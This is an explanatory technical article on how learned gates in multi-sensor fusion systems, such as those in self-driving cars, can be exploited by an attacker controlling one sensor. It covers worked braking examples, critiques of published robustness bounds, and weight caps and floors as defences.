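# Limiting how much a learned fusion system can trust any one sensor: weight bounds, Lipschitz gates and adversarially trained gates

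## How a learned gate divides trust among sensors

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into a single estimate. A self-driving car may carry cameras, a radar and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. These sensors have different weaknesses. A camera is useless in the dark, for example, while a LiDAR works almost as well as in daylight. Because the sensors seldom fail together, engineers expect the combined estimate to be more reliable than one from any single sensor. That depends on how much weight the system gives each sensor when they disagree. In many systems, a small neural network called the gate sets these weights separately for each input.

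### From readings to one fused score

Each sensor feeds a stream, an input channel with its own processing. Stream k delivers a raw reading x_k, such as one camera image. An encoder, a neural network trained for that type of data, turns the reading into features, which are a list of numbers describing it. A last layer can then turn the features into a score h_k(x_k), for instance how strongly this sensor alone indicates an obstacle. The gate computes a fusion weight w_k for each stream, and the system adds up the weighted scores:

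$$f(x) = \sum_{k} w_k(x)\, h_k(x_k)$$

Each score depends on one sensor's reading, but each weight depends on the readings of all the sensors together, written as plain x. Many systems apply the same sum to features instead of scores and compute the decision in later layers. "Trust" in a sensor means only the size of its fusion weight.

The running example is an invented car with three sensors that monitor the road ahead. Each sensor produces an obstacle score between −1 (the strongest evidence for a clear road) and 1 (the strongest evidence for an obstacle), and the car brakes if the fused score is above zero. There is an obstacle ahead, and the camera gives a score of 0.9, the LiDAR 0.8 and the radar 0.7. With equal weights of one third, the fused score is 0.8 and the car brakes.

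Gates differ in how they turn their raw outputs into weights. A softmax gate computes one raw number a_k per stream and sets

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The weights are then positive and sum to one, so one stream can gain only what the others lose. The fused score is a weighted average, and in the example it can never leave the range from −1 to 1. A sigmoid gate treats each raw number separately:

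$$w_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_k}}$$

Each sigmoid weight lies between 0 and 1, but no constraint links the weights, so all three may be close to 1 or all close to 0. With three weights of 0.9, the fused score in the example would be 2.16.

Kim, Koh and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Multi-modal Learning Based on Gated Information Fusion Network*, built a sigmoid gate into an object detector that combines a camera with a LiDAR. The gate joins the features of both sensors, passes them through one convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters over an image) and applies the sigmoid. This produces a map of weights for each sensor, with one weight per position in the image, so the detector can rely heavily on the camera in one part of the scene and only slightly in another. The gate computes each map from the features of both sensors, but the two maps need not sum to one.

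### NetGated and the idea of a zero weight

NetGated uses a simpler gate, with one weight per sensor. *Sensor modality fusion with CNNs for UGV autonomous driving in indoor environments* (Patel, Choromanska and colleagues, 2017) proposed this network for steering an unmanned ground vehicle with a camera and a LiDAR. *Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion* (Shim and Li, 2018) describes how it computes the weights. Each sensor's data passes through its own convolutional layers and then a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. The network joins the two resulting lists of numbers, and another fully connected layer maps the combined list to two fusion weights. The network then multiplies each sensor's features by that sensor's weight and adds the results, and its last layers turn the sum into a steering command.

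In *Imitation Learning for Obstacle Avoidance Using End-to-End CNN-Based Sensor Fusion*, Zain, Ammar and Shalaby (2025) rebuilt NetGated with a depth camera in place of the LiDAR. Their version turns the colour image and the depth image into 1,440 numbers each. The gate is small, with two layers. The first reduces the joined list of 2,880 numbers to 64, and the second reduces those 64 to the two weights. The network then weights the two sets of 1,440 numbers, adds them, and passes the sum through two more layers to produce a single output, the robot's turning speed.

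That sequence of steps includes neither a softmax nor a sigmoid, and two other facts suggest that the network really lacks them. When Zain and colleagues plotted the two weights during training, both rose together until they levelled off, which is impossible for two weights that sum to one. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (Shim, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) added a sigmoid and a softmax to its own NetGated-like network to bring the weights between 0 and 1, which would have had little purpose if the original weights already lay in that range. A NetGated weight can therefore probably exceed 1 or fall below 0. This would help an attacker, because nothing would limit the multiplier applied to the attacked sensor.

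The designers meant the gate to handle broken sensors. Because its weights are multipliers, giving a failing LiDAR a weight of zero keeps all of that sensor's noise out of the steering layers. Shim and colleagues note that a network without a gate can hardly achieve this. But the structure of NetGated does not force the weight to zero when a sensor breaks. The gate must learn that response from training data, and Shim and Li observed trained gates that gave the largest weight to an input other than the most informative one.

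In tests with broken sensors, learned fusion weights helped, but unevenly. In 2018 Kim and colleagues compared their detector with a copy whose fusion weights they fixed at one, after training both on images with blanked, covered, overexposed and noisy parts. They scored car detection by average precision (maximum 100), with these results on cars of moderate difficulty in the KITTI driving dataset:

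| Camera input | With gate | Weights fixed at one | Lead of the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 90.3 | 87.0 | 3.3 |
| Partly covered by a black box | 88.1 | 78.5 | 9.6 |
| Entirely blank | 78.1 | 74.3 | 3.8 |

The gate helped a great deal when part of the camera image was blocked, perhaps because a weight map can lower the weight of the blocked region alone. When the whole camera image was missing, the gate's advantage was hardly larger than when both sensors were intact.

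In a more recent trial, reported in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for a Mobile Robot Using CNN-Based Sensor Fusion*, Zain (2025) drove a robot with one of its two inputs missing. With only colour images, NetGated completed 3 of 6 runs, while two networks that only join the features completed none. With only depth images, NetGated completed 5 of 6 and the other two networks each completed all 6. Six runs per network are too few for a ranking. Zain also retrained each network with the missing input set to zero for the offline comparison, and it is unclear from the paper whether the robot used those retrained networks, so the drives are weak evidence about how a gate reacts to a sensor that fails after training.

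### An attacker who controls one sensor

Blank images and random noise are benign failures: nobody chose them to do harm. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, study a harsher case. Their single-source adversary may alter one stream in the worst possible way, within a fixed budget, and leaves the other streams untouched. For an attack on stream i, the altered reading is x_i + δ, with

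$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \delta,\, x_{-i}),\, y\big)$$

Here y is the correct answer, and x₋ᵢ is the readings from all the other streams. The loss 𝓛, which is minimized during training, grows as the output gets worse. The budget ε limits the size of the change, measured by some norm. Yang and colleagues allowed a budget of 8/256 on the video frames in their test on kitchen videos. If that limit applies to each pixel separately, no pixel changes by more than about 3% of the brightness range, which a person would barely notice.

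Attackers usually search for δ with projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD computes how the loss responds to each element of the attacked reading and changes the reading slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the altered reading is then outside the budget, PGD moves it to the nearest point inside. It repeats this for a set number of steps, and Yang and colleagues used ten in their experiments. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the damage it finds is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same budget could do, and a defence that withstands PGD may still fail against a better search.

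An adversarial perturbation differs from a benign failure more than its small budget suggests, because the adversary tailors it to the network. A dead camera delivers black frames whatever the network does with them, so engineers can collect such frames and train the gate on them. But if the gate has learned to give low weight to dark or noisy images, PGD searches for a change that raises the loss without making the image dark or noisy. High accuracy on many kinds of failure is therefore weak evidence of how the gate will perform on an input within the budget that someone chose because the network handles it badly.

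Physical attackers, who use tools such as lasers and radio transmitters, have much coarser control over a sensor's readings than the formula allows. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, including false satellite-positioning signals, LiDAR points injected by laser, and radar jamming. For example, faking an object less than 5 metres away remains difficult against modern LiDARs. A more practical attack places a moving phantom car farther away and sustains it over many frames, until the targeted car predicts that the phantom will enter its path and brakes hard. But a phantom car changes the LiDAR reading a lot and would exceed a budget meant for invisible pixel changes, so the budget has to fit the sensor. The running example uses the largest possible budget, letting the attacker move one sensor's score anywhere between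 −1 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that an injected error reaches the vehicle's planning and control only if it dominates the fusion step. Yang and colleagues found that two intact sensors often do not prevent this. In ordinary fusion networks with three streams, an attack on any one stream could outweigh the other two, and a three-stream network under attack did not reliably do better than a single-stream network under the same attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and other physical agents, still lists the fragility of multimodal fusion among the challenges that the field has overlooked.

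### Why the gate is a target

A gate can turn an attacked stream down, but only by reading that stream, which lets an attacker influence the gate. In both NetGated and the detector of Kim and colleagues, the gate takes the joined features of all sensors as its input. Anyone who alters the LiDAR reading therefore alters the LiDAR's features and, through the gate, the weights of both the LiDAR and the camera. Even a weight of zero only removes the LiDAR's features from the sum; they still enter the gate and help to set the camera's weight.

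In the running example, suppose the attacker controls the radar and pushes its score from 0.7 down to −1. If the weights stay at one third each, the fused score drops from 0.8 to about 0.23, which greatly reduces the margin, but the car still brakes. Suppose instead that a softmax gate sets the weights, starting from raw outputs of 0 for all three sensors, and that the altered radar reading also raises the radar's raw output to 3. The radar's weight rises to 0.91, the camera and the LiDAR get about 0.045 each, and the fused score falls to −0.83. The car does not brake, even though the camera and the LiDAR still report the obstacle with unchanged scores.

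A radar reading with that double effect may or may not exist, depending on the gate. Ordinary training does not rule it out, because it optimizes the weights for the training data and places no limit on how far they may move on other inputs. The attacker needs no separate method for the gate. PGD follows the gradient of the loss back through the whole network, so the input it finds shifts the weights as well as the scores whenever that raises the loss further.

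The problem extends beyond sensors to mixtures of experts. In these networks, several sub-networks, called experts, process an input, and a gate, called a router, sets how much each expert contributes. Experts don't need separate sensors, so a single altered input may reach all of them and the router at once.

Designers can restrict the gate in three ways. The first is to bound the weights, with a cap on the highest weight a stream can receive and a floor under the lowest. A cap of 0.5 would have kept the radar in the example from reaching 0.91. The second is to leave the range of the weights open but limit how much they change when the input changes. Designers do this by building the gate so that its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input, stays below a chosen value. A small change in the radar reading could then shift the weights only slightly.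 The third is adversarial training, which generates altered inputs against the current model throughout training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. This should teach the gate to lower the weight of a stream that someone has tampered with, as in the defence of Yang and colleagues, where an added network learns to identify the stream that is inconsistent with the rest.

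## Why a small weight does not guarantee a small influence

All three restrictions act on the gate, but the weights it produces do not show how much harm a sensor can do. A radar with only 5% of the weight can still do a lot of harm, either because its weight changes during the attack or because the score that the weight multiplies is very large. To see how much room each of these leaves an attacker, we need a measure of harm that does not start from the weight.

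The influence of stream k is the largest change in the fused output that an attacker can cause by altering that stream alone, within a stated limit:

$$I_k(x) = \max_{x'_k \in A(x_k)} \big| f(x'_k,\, x_{-k}) - f(x) \big|$$

Here A(x_k) is the set of readings the attacker's budget allows in place of x_k. If the fused output is a list of features, a norm replaces the absolute value. Influence depends on the input, so a guarantee has to hold for the largest I_k over all the inputs it covers. The example car's braking decision is safe as long as the influence is smaller than the fused score's distance from zero.

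A fusion weight is the multiplier applied to a stream on one input, before any attack. It does not show how far the score it is computed from can move. The same is true of the attention scores in attention-based fusion, where a network compares the streams' features and turns the results into weights with a softmax. People often average the weights over a dataset to rank sensors by importance, which loses still more information. Rheude, Hegselmann and colleagues (2026) measured this in a gated model in *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction*. For each stream, they recorded the mean weight and the cosine similarity between the stream's features before and after gating, which is 1 if gating leaves their direction unchanged. In a synthetic dataset, one stream had a mean weight of 0.34 and a similarity of 0.44, so gating had altered it heavily. In a hospital dataset, the laboratory results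 had nearly the same mean weight, 0.37, but a similarity of 0.94, so gating had hardly changed them.

### Two paths from one sensor to the output

Write x′ for the full set of readings after an attack in which only x_k has changed. Subtract the old output from the new one, and add and subtract the term w_k(x′)h_k(x_k). Since the scores of the other streams are the same before and after, the difference splits into two parts:

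$$f(x') - f(x) = \underbrace{w_k(x')\,\big[h_k(x'_k) - h_k(x_k)\big]}_{\text{direct path}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{i} \big[w_i(x') - w_i(x)\big]\, h_i(x_i)}_{\text{gate path}}$$

This identity holds for every gate and for changes of any size. The direct path is the change in the attacked stream's score multiplied by that stream's weight after the attack. The gate path is the change in the fused output that the shift in weights would cause if all the scores kept their original values.

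If the weights sum to one, let m be the total weight that changes hands, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. At worst, all of it moves from the stream with the highest original score to the stream with the lowest, or the other way round, so

$$|\text{gate path}| \;\le\; m \,\big(\max_i h_i(x_i) - \min_i h_i(x_i)\big)$$

The gate path therefore has almost no effect when the original scores agree. A sigmoid gate lacks this protection because it sets each weight independently. If the camera and the LiDAR both score 0.8 and both weights drop from 0.9 to 0.1, the fused score drops from 1.44 to 0.16 even though the sensors agree.

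In the running example with only the camera and the LiDAR, their scores are 0.9 and 0.8. A softmax gate gives each a weight of 0.5, so the fused score is 0.85. The attacker then alters the image so that the camera's score drops to −1. If the weights stay at 0.5, the fused score is −0.10. If the altered image also raises the camera's weight to 0.9, the fused score is −0.82. The table adds a second car whose camera starts with a weight of only 0.05.

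| Camera weight before the attack | Fused score before | After, weights fixed | After, camera weight 0.9 | Fall with fixed weights | Actual fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.82 | 0.95 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.805 | 0.71 | −0.82 | 0.095 | 1.625 |

A bound computed from the starting weights would be a fall of 0.95 in the first car and 0.095 in the second. The real falls are almost equal, because the attack ends with the same weights in both cars. In the second car, where the camera's weight started at 0.05, the real fall is 17 times the bound.

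For the first car, the direct path contributes 0.9 × (−1.9) = −1.71 and the gate path contributes +0.04. The gate path is tiny because the original scores nearly agreed, but the gate still made the attack much worse by raising the multiplier in the direct path from 0.5 to 0.9. The split can also use the old weight in the direct path, provided that the gate path then uses the scores after the attack. The contributions are then −0.95 and −0.72, with the same total of −1.67. A fixed-weight bound leaves out the −0.72. So a designer who wants to control the gate has to limit both the weight that the attacked stream can end up with and the amount of weight that can move.

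The gate path can also do harm on its own. Suppose a car has a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, and the radar's weight is zero both before and after the attack. In the dark, the camera wrongly gives −0.5 while the LiDAR gives 0.8. The gate responds to the darkness by putting a weight of 0.1 on the camera and 0.9 on the LiDAR, for a fused score of 0.67. If a false radar reading makes the gate swap those two weights, the fused score becomes −0.37. The radar's influence is therefore at least 1.04, even though its own score never entered the sum. The gate path can change the fused score most when the other sensors disagree, as they do in night driving, which is also when the car most needs a gate.

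Nor does it help to measure sensitivity at the clean input. For a softmax gate, a small increase in the raw output a_k changes the fused score, through the weights alone, at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = w_k\,(h_k - f)$$

For the camera that starts at a weight of 0.05, this slope is only about 0.005, but it is −0.45 once the camera's score is at −1 and its weight has reached 0.5. An attack that takes many steps, such as PGD, can exploit the steep region even though the starting point is nearly flat. To raise the camera's weight from 0.05 to 0.9, the attacker has to increase the camera's raw output relative to the LiDAR's by about 5.1. Whether any permitted image does that depends on the gate.

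### Two published bounds that hold the weights fixed

Two recent papers on fusion models contain inequalities in which a stream's effect shrinks in proportion to its weight. Neither inequality covers the case in the table above.

Patapati (2025), in *CLARGA*, describes a network that fuses any number of streams. Each encoder produces a list of features. In three rounds of message passing, every stream then receives a weighted sum of the other streams' features, with attention weights that the network computes from the features themselves. Finally a softmax gives each stream a read-out weight β_k, and the network adds up the results. If a stream is missing, a learned placeholder called the mask stands in for its features. Patapati's proposition concerns the swap of one stream for the mask. If the encoders have a Lipschitz constant of L, and the read-out weights are non-negative and sum to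 one, then

$$\|z^{\text{full}} - z^{\text{masked}}\| \;\le\; L\,\beta_k\,\|x_k\|$$

where z is the fused list of features. If the layers that turn z into a prediction have a Lipschitz constant of K, the prediction changes by at most K times as much.

Taken at face value, this result would guarantee that a small weight means a small influence, at least for a missing stream. The proof sketch has three steps: the swap changes the features of stream k by at most L‖x_k‖, the message-passing rounds do not enlarge the change, and the final sum multiplies it by β_k. In the second step, Patapati treats the attention weights as fixed, but the network gives a missing stream no attention, so the swap redistributes the weights by design. The read-out weights also change, because the network computes them from the last round's output features.

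The sketch would fail even if all the weights were fixed. During message passing, the other streams take in features of stream k, and those features reach the final sum through the other streams' read-out weights. The swap can therefore change z even when β_k is zero, where the inequality allows no change. The opening step also has a gap, because the Lipschitz condition bounds the distance between two encoder outputs, and the encoder does not produce the mask. The step would work if the mask equalled the encoder's output for an all-zero reading, but the training does not enforce this.

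Only a much simpler claim holds. In a single weighted sum with constant weights and a mask of that special kind, replacing stream k changes the result by at most Lβ_k‖x_k‖. This bound covers only the direct path. Patapati's tests, like the proposition, deal with missing data, not attacks. On pairs of noisy digit images and spoken digits, accuracy fell from 77% to 62% without the audio and to 48% without the image.

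Rheude and colleagues work with a different kind of fusion, which multiplies features instead of adding them. Their model does retrieval: given a patient's laboratory results and heart trace, it searches a set of chest X-rays for the one from the same patient. It turns each of the three into a list of numbers, multiplies the lists position by position and sums the products to get a matching score. An error in one list therefore passes through the numbers in the other two. If the list for stream c changes by δ, the score changes by at most

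$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\|\delta\|\,\|a\|$$

where a is the position-by-position product of the other lists and τ is a constant that sets the scale.

Their gate pulls a doubtful list e towards a learned neutral list n. It replaces e by βe + (1 − β)n, with

$$\beta = 1 - \alpha + \alpha\,(1 - p)\,w$$

Here w is the gate's weight for the stream, p is a probability that lowers the weights of all streams except the one being searched for, and α is a strength setting between 0 and 1. The gate multiplies the bound by β, and the bound then uses the gated lists throughout. Since β cannot fall below 1 − α, a stream with a weight of zero still keeps a fraction 1 − α of its original signal, which is 80% at a strength of 0.2. That probably helps to explain why mean weights of 0.34 and 0.37 went with such different amounts of change.

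In the derivation, Rheude and colleagues hold w, β and n fixed while the stream changes. In the model, w comes from a comparison between the target's features and those of the stream in question, so an attack on that stream moves it. (The probability p depends on the target alone and does stay put.) Let β′ be the value after the attack. The gated list then changes by

$$\beta'\,\delta \;+\; (\beta' - \beta)\,(e - n)$$

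These are again a direct path and a gate path, but the published bound contains only the direct path, and it uses the old β instead of the new one. The derivation also omits the model's last step, which rescales the gated list to length one. If e and n point in nearly opposite directions, their mixture can be very short, and rescaling it then magnifies the error.

The experiments in the same paper show that the weights do move. Rheude and colleagues built a synthetic task in which one of two supporting streams comes from the wrong sample. When every sample had such a mismatch, the gate raised the share of correct first-ranked answers from 33% to 87%. The mean weights shifted away from whichever stream was mismatched, as the gate intends but the derivation rules out. On the three medical datasets the gains were smaller, between about 1 and 7 percentage points. But a stream taken from another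 sample at random is a benign failure. An attacker would look for a change that moves the weight toward the corrupted stream, and neither Patapati nor Rheude and colleagues tested that.

### One third of the weight, fixed

A designer could respond by replacing the gate with constant weights. The gate path is then exactly zero, and equal weights keep any one sensor from dominating the sum. Several years ago, Yang and colleagues used such a system as one of their baselines. They trained a separate network on clean data for each of three streams and averaged the outputs, giving each stream a fixed weight of one third. For the classification tasks they averaged the logits, the raw class scores before a softmax turns them into probabilities. For object detection they averaged the raw outputs just before the layer that produces the boxes.

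On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person kitchen videos, the system has to name the action as a verb and a noun from the picture, the motion and the sound. On KITTI it has to find cars from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map computed from two cameras. PGD attacked one stream at a time:

| Attacked stream | EPIC-Kitchens, correct actions (%) | Attacked stream | KITTI, average precision for cars |
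| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.6 | None | 93.6 |
| Picture | 0.0 | Camera | 12.6 |
| Motion | 0.0 | LiDAR depth | 3.2 |
| Sound | 0.0 | Stereo depth | 3.1 |

The attack budgets were 8/256 for picture and motion, 0.8 on the scale of the sound spectrogram, and 16/256 for all three KITTI streams. The two untouched streams held enough information for far better results. Networks that Yang and colleagues trained without the attacked stream got between 21.9% and 25.6% of the actions right and scored at least 90 on cars. In a third task, classifying a film reviewer's comments as positive or negative, replacing one word per sentence cut accuracy from 78.1% to 35.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

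The attack also worked without knowledge of the fusion. Yang and colleagues computed perturbations against a classifier that used only the attacked stream, with no access to the fused system or the other two inputs. Given these perturbations, the averaging system classified at most 0.5% of the actions correctly. This is expected for a plain average, because a perturbation that raises one stream's logit for a wrong class raises the fused logit for that class by a third as much, whatever the other streams' logits are.

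The system had no gate, so the whole collapse went through the direct path. A weight of one third only divides the change in a logit by three. Suppose each of three streams puts the right class 2 points ahead of a wrong one. An attacker who turns one stream's lead into a deficit of more than 4 makes the wrong class win, because a deficit of exactly 4 gives a tie, (2 + 2 − 4)/3 = 0. Nothing in an ordinary network prevents a logit from moving that far. Logits have no fixed size, so averaging them differs from counting votes, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a form of soft voting between the streams.

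Research on distributed training has an exact version of this argument. There, many computers each send a list of proposed changes to a central server, which averages the lists to update a model. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum with non-zero weights can withstand even one computer that sends arbitrary values. The proof is one line. In the notation of sensor fusion, an attacker who wants the fused output to be U, and who knows the other scores, sends

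$$h_k = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big(U - \sum_{i \ne k} w_i h_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out at U. A smaller weight only raises the score that the attacker has to send. If stream k has a weight of 0.01 and all the others score 0.8, pushing the fused score to −1 takes a score of about −179. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) gives a similar counterexample in which a single bad input reverses the direction of an average.

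An attacker on a sensor has less freedom than this, because the perturbation must stay within the budget and pass through the encoder, which may not be able to output −179 for any permitted image. The lemma shows that the weights alone provide no guarantee, and how much an attacker can do depends on the range of scores within reach. In the tests of Yang and colleagues, that range was clearly wide enough. Blanchard and colleagues also note that the server could set the bad computer's weight to zero if it could detect which one was bad. A gate is meant to provide that detection, but it also gives an attacker a path through the gate itself.

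### Bounded influence in statistics

Statisticians faced the same problem with outliers long before anyone used neural networks to fuse sensors. A standard example is Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light. Their mean is 26.2 in the dataset's coded units, and each measurement has a weight of 1/66, or 1.5%. Changing the lowest from −44 to −1000 lowers the mean to 11.7. The 10% trimmed mean, which discards the lowest and highest tenths of the data before averaging, stays at 27.4.

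The field of robust statistics measures this with the influence function, for which the Swiss-based statistician Frank Hampel is known. Take an estimate T computed from a distribution F, mix in a small share t of observations that all have the value z, and divide the resulting change in T by t:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\Delta_z\big) - T(F)}{t}$$

where Δ_z is the distribution that has all its mass at z. For the mean this comes to z minus the mean, which grows without limit as z moves away. Robust estimators have a bounded influence function, so an observation stops gaining pull however extreme it becomes. The largest absolute value of the function is the gross-error sensitivity. A separate measure, the local-shift sensitivity, captures the effect of moving an observation slightly to a neighbouring value, and it closely resembles a Lipschitz constant. An estimator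 can do well on one and badly on the other, just as a fusion system can have bounded scores and a gate that jumps.

Peter Huber's loss function of 1964 shows how to get a bounded influence without throwing data away. It grows with the square of an error up to a chosen threshold, and only linearly beyond it. The pull of an observation on the estimate is the slope of the loss, so it rises with distance up to the threshold and is constant from there on. The counterpart in fusion is to clip each score before weighting it:

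$$\tilde{h}_k = \max\big(-c,\; \min(c,\, h_k)\big)$$

Clipping the scores limits the direct path to at most 2c times the weight after the attack. The example car already does this, with c = 1. The drawback is that a sensor with overwhelming genuine evidence then counts no more than one that has just reached the threshold.

The analogy is limited because a statistician usually has many measurements of one quantity, while a car has two or three sensors that measure different things. The statistician can use the median, which withstands arbitrary errors in almost half of the measurements. With three sensor scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −1, the median is 0.8 and the car brakes. With two sensors, the median is the same as the mean, and there is no majority to show which sensor is wrong.

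For a gate whose weights sum to one, the pieces combine into a single bound. Let c be the clipping threshold, u the highest weight that the attacked stream can have after the attack, m the most weight that the attack can move, and S the spread of the original clipped scores. Then

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \;\le\; 2c\,u + m\,S$$

Without clipping, c is infinite, and so is the bound for any u above zero. Without a limit on u, the attacked stream can take all the weight and pull the output across the whole range of scores. Without a limit on m, even a stream with no weight can do what the radar did in the dark. A guarantee therefore needs tight limits on all three. In the car with two sensors, the attacker must not be able to lower the fused score by 0.85. The scores lie between −1 and 1 and their spread is 0.1, so if the gate can move at most 0.1 of the weight, the bound protects the braking decision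 only if u is below 0.42, which is less than the 0.5 each sensor has under equal weighting.

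## Upper and lower bounds on fusion weights

A designer can keep an attacked sensor's weight below a chosen value by building that limit into the gate. The limit holds for every input, including unforeseen attacks, and takes almost no computation to enforce. However, it also caps the weights of working sensors when another sensor has failed, which can prevent the gate from ignoring the failed one.

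### How a cap implies a floor

Take K streams whose weights are never negative and sum to one. The cap c is the highest weight that any stream may receive, and the floor e is the lowest. (In this section c no longer stands for the threshold at which scores are clipped.) If every stream has at least the floor, the other K − 1 streams hold at least (K − 1)e between them, and stream k can have no more than what is left:

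$$w_k \;\le\; 1 - (K-1)\,e$$

So a floor implies a cap. The same subtraction works in the other direction. If no stream exceeds the cap, the others hold at most (K − 1)c, and

$$w_k \;\ge\; 1 - (K-1)\,c$$

This lower bound restricts the weights only if it is positive, which requires a cap below 1/(K − 1). The cap must also be at least 1/K, because otherwise the weights could not add up to one.

| Number of streams | Cap implied by a floor of 0.1 | Floor implied by a cap of 0.4 |
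| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.9 | impossible, the weights cannot reach one |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | none |
| 5 | 0.6 | none |

With four or more streams, a cap of 0.4 lets the gate give some of them zero weight, so a designer who wants a floor has to add one separately.

A cap stops a corrupted stream from dominating the sum, while a floor stops an attacker from suppressing the clean streams. In the night-driving example, a false radar reading moved most of the weight from the LiDAR to a camera that could not see. The radar never had any weight, so a cap on it would have changed nothing. A floor of 0.4 under the LiDAR would have kept the fused score just above zero, at 0.02.

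With two streams, an upper bound on one weight sets a lower bound on the other, because the weights sum to one. Capping both weights at one half therefore fixes them at one half. The network may still contain a gate, but its output has no effect.

### Which cap keeps the car braking

In the car with three sensors, the camera scores 0.9, the LiDAR 0.8 and the radar 0.7. The attacker pushes the camera's score to −1 and, in the worst case, also moves the weights as far as the cap allows. The most harmful choice gives the camera the full cap, gives the radar as much as possible because its score is the lower of the two clean ones, and leaves the rest to the LiDAR. For caps between one third and one half, the fused score is then

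$$f_{\text{worst}} = -c + 0.7\,c + 0.8\,(1 - 2c) = 0.8 - 1.9\,c$$

| Cap | Camera weight | LiDAR weight | Radar weight | Worst fused score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.66 |

The sign flips at a cap of 0.8/1.9, or about 0.42. A cap of one half is therefore too high to prevent the flip, even though it stops any sensor from holding a majority of the weight. The attacker's score of −1 is more extreme than the clean scores, so it can flip the sign with less than half of the weight.

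The threshold depends on how confident the clean sensors are. If s is the lowest clean score, the fused score is at least −c + (1 − c)s, which is positive whenever

$$c < \frac{s}{1+s}$$

For s = 0.7 this gives 0.41, slightly stricter than 0.42 because it treats the LiDAR's score as if it were also only 0.7. Since c cannot be lower than 1/K, a cap can satisfy this condition only if s exceeds 1/(K − 1). Clean scores must therefore be above 0.25 with five sensors and above 0.5 with three. With two sensors they would have to be above 1, which is outside the range, so no cap shared by both sensors can guarantee that a two-sensor car brakes. Separate caps can protect against a false score from one of them. Capping the camera at 0.4 and leaving the LiDAR uncapped keeps the fused score at 0.08 or more when the camera gives a false score, but the car then depends on the LiDAR's score being correct.

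This calculation assumes that scores stay between −1 and 1, so a trained network needs clipped scores as well as a weight cap. It also assumes that only one sensor is attacked. With a cap of 0.4 per sensor, two attacked sensors could together hold 80% of the weight. Finally, it assumes that the clean sensors are right. If the camera wrongly scores −0.5 in the dark while an attacker sets the radar to −1, the fused score is −0.23 even with three equal weights.

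A floor alone could give the same protection, but it would restrict the gate more. The floor would have to be about 0.29, which confines every weight to between 0.29 and 0.42. A cap of 0.42 allows weights from 0.16 to 0.42, so the gate can reduce a broken sensor's weight much further.

### Building the bound into the gate

Clipping a softmax gate's weights and then rescaling them to sum to one does not enforce a cap. Suppose the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the cap is 0.5. Clipping the first weight to 0.5 leaves a total of 0.7, and dividing by 0.7 raises that weight to 0.714. The final weight exceeds the cap by more when a stronger attack shifts more weight to one sensor. For example, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Leaving out the division doesn't help with braking, because the car responds only to the sign of the fused score, and dividing by a positive number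 doesn't change the sign.

A method that does work is to replace the gate's weights with the closest set of weights that respects the cap. Mathematicians call this a projection onto the capped simplex, the set of all permitted weights. If p_j is the gate's original weight for stream j, the new weight is

$$w_j = \max\big(0,\; \min(c,\; p_j - \tau)\big)$$

where τ is whatever number makes the new weights sum to one. In the example τ is −0.15, so each small weight gains 0.15 and the result is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Weights that already respect the cap stay as they are.

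*Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins, 2018) used a formula of this form to stop translation networks from repeating or dropping words. Each source word gets a total amount of attention, and its upper limit at each step is the amount not yet used. The paper compares the projection with the constrained softmax of Martins and Kreutzer (2017), which measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence and shares out the surplus in proportion to the existing weights. With a cap of 0.5, the constrained softmax turns weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 into 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, while the projection gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The projection therefore leaves more weight on a clean stream that an attacker has already pushed close to zero.

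The limits did little harm to the translations. On three language pairs, the constrained softmax scored from 0.28 points below to 0.35 points above an ordinary softmax on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale. The projection scored higher than the ordinary softmax on all three pairs.

If the upper limits in that system sum to less than one, no permitted weights exist, so Malaviya and colleagues add an artificial word without a limit to absorb the surplus. The equivalent in a car, a dummy stream with a constant score of zero, would be dangerous. With a cap of 0.4 on each of the three real sensors, an attacker could give the camera 0.4 and move the other 0.6 to the dummy. The fused score would then be −0.4, compared with +0.04 without the dummy, because the cap no longer guarantees the clean sensors a minimum weight.

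Mixing imposes a floor directly, by giving every stream the floor and letting the gate distribute only the remainder:

$$w_k = e + (1 - K e)\,p_k$$

With a floor of 0.1, the weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. No weight can go below 0.1 or above 0.8. Mixing also shrinks every change in the weights, here by 30%, even when the weights are far from a limit. A guaranteed cap of 0.5 with three streams requires a floor of 0.25, which shrinks every change by 75%.

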